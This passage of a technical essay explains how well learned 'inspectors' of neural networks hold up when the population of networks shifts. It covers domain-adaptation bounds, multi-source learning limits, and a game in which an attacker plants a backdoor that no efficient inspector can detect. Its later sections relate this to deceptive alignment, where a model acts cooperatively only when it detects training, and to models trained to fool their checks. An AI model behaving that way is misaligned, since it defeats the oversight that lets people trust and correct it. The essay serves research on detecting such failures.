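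An inspector's test score can be badly misleading, as the toy networks show. Those with $w_1 = 1$, $b_1 = -128$, $v_1 = 1$ and all other weights except $c$ at zero satisfy the specification when $c$ is at most −127. An inspector that has learned a slightly wrong cutoff might pass every network with $c$ up to −117. In today's population, half the networks satisfy the specification, 1% have $c$ between −126 and −117, and the rest have a larger $c$, so the inspector is wrong only about the 1%.

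Now suppose developers start adjusting their networks until they barely pass the developers' own tests. Half the networks still satisfy the specification, but the share with $c$ between −126 and −117 rises to 30%. The inspector's error rises from 1% to 30%, and its false-pass rate from 2% to 60%.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound on the error after such a change. Let $H$ be the class of inspectors under consideration. For every inspector $h$ in $H$,

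$$L_{\text{new}}(h) \;\leq\; L_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{H\Delta H} + \lambda.$$

- $L_{\text{old}}(h)$ is the inspector's error on the old population, which an ordinary test measures.
- $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{H\Delta H}$ measures how much the population has changed. For any two inspectors in $H$, compare how often they disagree about old networks with how often they disagree about new ones. This term is the largest such difference, over all pairs.
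- $\lambda$ is the lowest possible value of $L_{\text{old}}(g) + L_{\text{new}}(g)$ for a single inspector $g$ in $H$. It is small if some inspector does well on both populations.

In the example, let $H$ contain all cutoffs on $c$. Two cutoffs disagree about the networks whose $c$ lies between them. The largest change in the share of such networks from the old population to the new is the rise from 1% to 30%, so the middle term is 0.29. The correct cutoff makes no mistakes on either population, so $\lambda = 0$. The bound is $0.01 + 0.29 + 0 = 0.30$, which equals the new error.

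The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the inspector that achieves $\lambda$. If $h$ is wrong about a new network, then either $h^*$ is wrong about it too or the two disagree. The probability that they disagree is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{H\Delta H}$ higher on new networks than on old ones. On old networks they disagree only when one of them is wrong, which happens with probability at most $L_{\text{old}}(h) + L_{\text{old}}(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound.

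### Which of these terms can an auditor measure?

An auditor can estimate the middle term without knowing whether any of the new networks satisfies the specification. The method is to train a model, from a class derived from $H$, to tell old networks from new ones. The more accurately it can do so, the larger the term. Ben-David and colleagues add an allowance for sampling error,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

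where $d$ is the VC dimension of $H$, $m$ is the number of networks from each population, and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. For cutoffs on $c$, which have a VC dimension of 1, the allowance at 95% confidence is 0.19 with 10,000 networks from each population and 0.02 with a million. If the VC dimension were a million, the allowance with a million networks would be over 21, which makes the bound useless.

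The middle term can also be large when nothing important has changed. Suppose $H$ includes cutoffs on $w_2$, which has no effect on the output when $v_2 = 0$. If $w_2$ was always negative in the old population and is always positive in the new one, the middle term is 1, but an inspector that uses only $c$ may still be as accurate as before. Something like this is likely in practice, because networks keep strong traces of their initial weights, and these traces make two generations easy to tell apart.

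To estimate $\lambda$, the auditor needs labelled networks from the new population. Suppose half the networks in each population violate the specification. Among inputs above 200, the violating networks in the old population output 1 only at $x = 255$, while those in the new population do so only from 201 to 210. If every inspector in $H$ checks just one input, each misses all the violations in at least one population, so $\lambda = 0.5$. Adding an inspector that checks all 55 inputs above 200 reduces $\lambda$ to zero. But a larger class can increase the middle term because it contains more pairs of inspectors that might disagree.

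*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) notes that $\lambda$ is usually intractable to compute and often makes the bound very loose. It offers another bound that replaces $\lambda$ with the difference between the correct labels in the two populations. If the inspector sees the full weights and the specification is precise, this difference is zero, because a network's label doesn't depend on which population it came from. If the inspector sees only activations, the difference may be large, because a pattern that accompanies deception in one generation of models could be harmless in the next.

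If there are enough labelled networks from the new population, the auditor can avoid these difficulties by testing the inspector again. With only a few, Ben-David and colleagues suggest training on both populations and minimising a weighted sum of the two errors,

$$\alpha \hat{L}_{\text{new}}(h) + (1-\alpha)\hat{L}_{\text{old}}(h).$$

A larger $\alpha$ reduces the bias from the old population but makes the result depend more on a small sample. The best $\alpha$ depends on the number of examples and on how different the populations are.

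Neither remedy works well if a company trains only one or two models in a generation. The company could make thousands of fine-tuned copies for a test, but all the copies would share the peculiarities of the original. The inspector's score on them would predict its accuracy on further copies of that model, but not on the next model trained from scratch.

### Would many earlier populations help?

An auditor could also collect labelled networks from many companies and earlier generations. In *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) studied how much such collections can help in a seemingly favourable case, where the same classifier is the best in $H$ for every population.

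Even then, some populations are more useful than others. Hanneke and Kpotufe measure this with a *transfer exponent* $\rho$. Write $E(h)$ for the amount by which a classifier's error exceeds the lowest error in $H$. A source population has exponent $\rho$ for a target population if, for some constant $C$, every classifier in $H$ satisfies

$$E_{\text{target}}(h) \leq C\,E_{\text{source}}(h)^{1/\rho}.$$

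$n$ source examples are worth roughly $n^{1/\rho}$ target examples. If $\rho = 2$, 10,000 old networks are worth about 100 new ones.

Transfer between two populations of networks can work better in one direction than the other. If few networks in the first population have $c$ near the correct cutoff, a learner trained on it can't locate the cutoff precisely, and it will misjudge more networks in a second population where many have $c$ near the cutoff. A learner trained on the second population can locate the cutoff quickly and will do well on both.

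The no-free-lunch theorem in their paper concerns a learner that doesn't know which sources are useful. When labels are noisy, there are problems on which such a learner can guarantee no better rate than it could with examples from the target alone, however many sources there are. On the same problems, a learner given a ranking of the sources by usefulness can make its excess error as small as we like if there are enough sources.

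A simplified case shows why. Suppose ten useful populations each supply three correct labels for the same doubtful kind of network, and a million useless populations each supply three labels chosen by coin toss. By chance, about 125,000 of the useless populations will supply "matches" three times, and about as many will supply "does not match" three times. These two counts typically differ by several hundred, so ten more unanimous populations on one side make no visible difference. Someone who knew which ten populations to trust could read the answer from their labels.

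The original proof works only if each source has few examples. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, proved a similar result for any number of examples per source, as long as there are enough sources. Their construction needs at least

$$n^{n\beta/(1-\beta)}$$

sources with $n$ examples each, where $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when there is less noise. For $\beta = 1/2$, this is ten billion sources if each has ten examples, and $10^{200}$ if each has a hundred. No auditor will ever have that many, and whether the result holds with far fewer sources is an open question.

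The theorem also stops applying when the labels are reliable. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that pooling all the data and picking the classifier with the fewest mistakes is nearly optimal when $\beta = 1$, which includes the case where labels always follow a fixed rule in $H$. So an auditor with a precise specification and correct labels can safely combine populations if one inspector in $H$ suits them all. The linear inspector that Horwitz and colleagues tested may not have met this condition, since its score fell when they added networks from other families.

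If labels are noisy, outside knowledge about which labellers are more careful or which earlier models most resemble the next one can help. A roughly correct ranking of the sources may be enough. Hanneke and Kpotufe also show that a learner doesn't need a ranking if a fixed share of the sources, such as half, are close to the target.

### When someone designs a network to pass

A test score is a poor guide when someone chooses the network to get past the inspector. Suppose an inspector passes only 0.1% of randomly drawn violating networks. An attacker who can run the inspector needs to try about 1,000 such networks, on average, to find one that passes. The measured false-pass rate is correct for random draws, but the attacker submits only networks that already passed.

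Developers can have the same effect without meaning to, because training a model against an inspector favours networks that pass, whether or not they satisfy the specification, and so changes the population. The ARC researcher quoted earlier is willing to use samples to learn what people ask a model, but not to learn how the model behaves, because training has optimised its weights "to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us". ARC's plan includes training models against an estimate of how often they would fail catastrophically, so the estimate has to remain accurate while models are trained against it.

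Under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can even plant a flaw that no efficient inspector could detect by examining the whole model, including all its weights. For this reason, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied an easier task, in which a defender judges one input at a time. They describe it as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class.
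2. Chance picks one input from this distribution as the *trigger*.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at the trigger, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. A coin toss determines whether the defender receives $f$ with an ordinary random input, or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender can examine the function in full and has to say which case it is.

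The random trigger is essential, as the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input shows. If the attacker knew the trigger from the start, they could choose $f$ to output 1 there and $f^*$ to output 1 at another input chosen at random. $f^*$ would then look like any other function in the class, and the trigger like any other input, so the defender could only guess.

### When does the defender win?

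With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every game if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. The defender draws about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, runs the function on them, and uses only these results to predict the function's output on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh inputs and raises the alarm if the function's actual output differs from the majority prediction.

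This works because altered inputs are rare. At least four batches in five contain none, so most predictions reflect the original function's behaviour. The proof limits the defender's chance of losing to about $15d\varepsilon$. For $d = 100$ and one altered input in a million, this is 0.15%. With one altered input in 1,000, the limit is 1.5, which is no guarantee because a probability can't exceed 1.

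For example, suppose the defender receives the toy network with $c = -126$ and the input 255, with all 256 inputs equally likely. Each batch has about 51 inputs and misses 255 about 82% of the time. When a batch misses 255, all its outputs are 0, so the natural prediction for 255 is also 0. The network actually outputs 1, which reveals the alteration.

The defender fails at larger values of $\varepsilon$ for the same reason as the learner in the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose the class can produce every combination of outputs on $d$ equally likely inputs. The attacker can then change the output at the trigger alone, which alters a fraction $1/d$ of the inputs. The resulting function is also in the class and is no more unusual than any other function there. Large networks can have very large VC dimensions. If $d$ is a billion, the guarantee is useful only when far fewer than one input in 15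 billion is altered.

The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. However, if an efficient algorithm can PAC learn the class, the defender can defend efficiently by using that algorithm to make the predictions.

Christiano and colleagues show that defence can also be much faster than learning for decision trees. A decision tree checks one yes-or-no feature of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a random input reaches a given leaf at depth $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input therefore reaches depth 30 or more with probability at most $1{,}000 \times 2^{-30}$, or about one in a million.

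Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth $k_1$ in the original tree and $k_2$ in the altered one. The two trees give different outputs on every input that agrees with the trigger on the features checked along both paths, and these inputs make up at least $2^{-(k_1+k_2)}$ of all inputs. If the attacker may change the output on at most $2^{-60}$ of inputs, then $k_1 + k_2$ must be at least 60. Because the trigger is random, $k_1$ is almost certainly below 30, so $k_2$ must be above 30. The defender only has to check whether the input reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

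No such shortcut exists for general circuits, which can carry out any efficient computation, if two common cryptographic assumptions hold: some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the strong form of obfuscation described earlier is possible. The attacker can then change a circuit's output on a single input out of $2^n$ and hide the change so well that an efficient defender does hardly better than a coin toss. A defender with unlimited time would still win nearly every game, so the obstacle is computational rather than statistical.

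### From planted triggers to deceptive models

Christiano and colleagues study the game as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively while it detects signs of being in training and uncooperatively otherwise. They point out that the defender's success depends most on triggers being chosen at random, which is where the analogy is weakest, because nobody chooses a deceptive model's triggers that way. They are also wary of defences based on learning, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception.

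A defence that examines how the function computes its output, like the depth check for trees, might carry over better. It would have to detect the mechanism that computes whether the model is in training. Looking for unusual activity in individual parts may not be enough. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a simple one on only one input. On random inputs, every gate in the altered formula receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so no gate receives an unusual combination on the input where the formulas differ.

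Developers can also watch a model's training, which the defender in the game cannot do. The researcher at ARC proposed this as a way around obfuscation. In the proof for general circuits, the attacker builds the altered circuit from a secret key, and a defender who had the original key could easily detect the trigger. Christiano and colleagues therefore call for research on versions of the game that give the defender more information about how the function was built.
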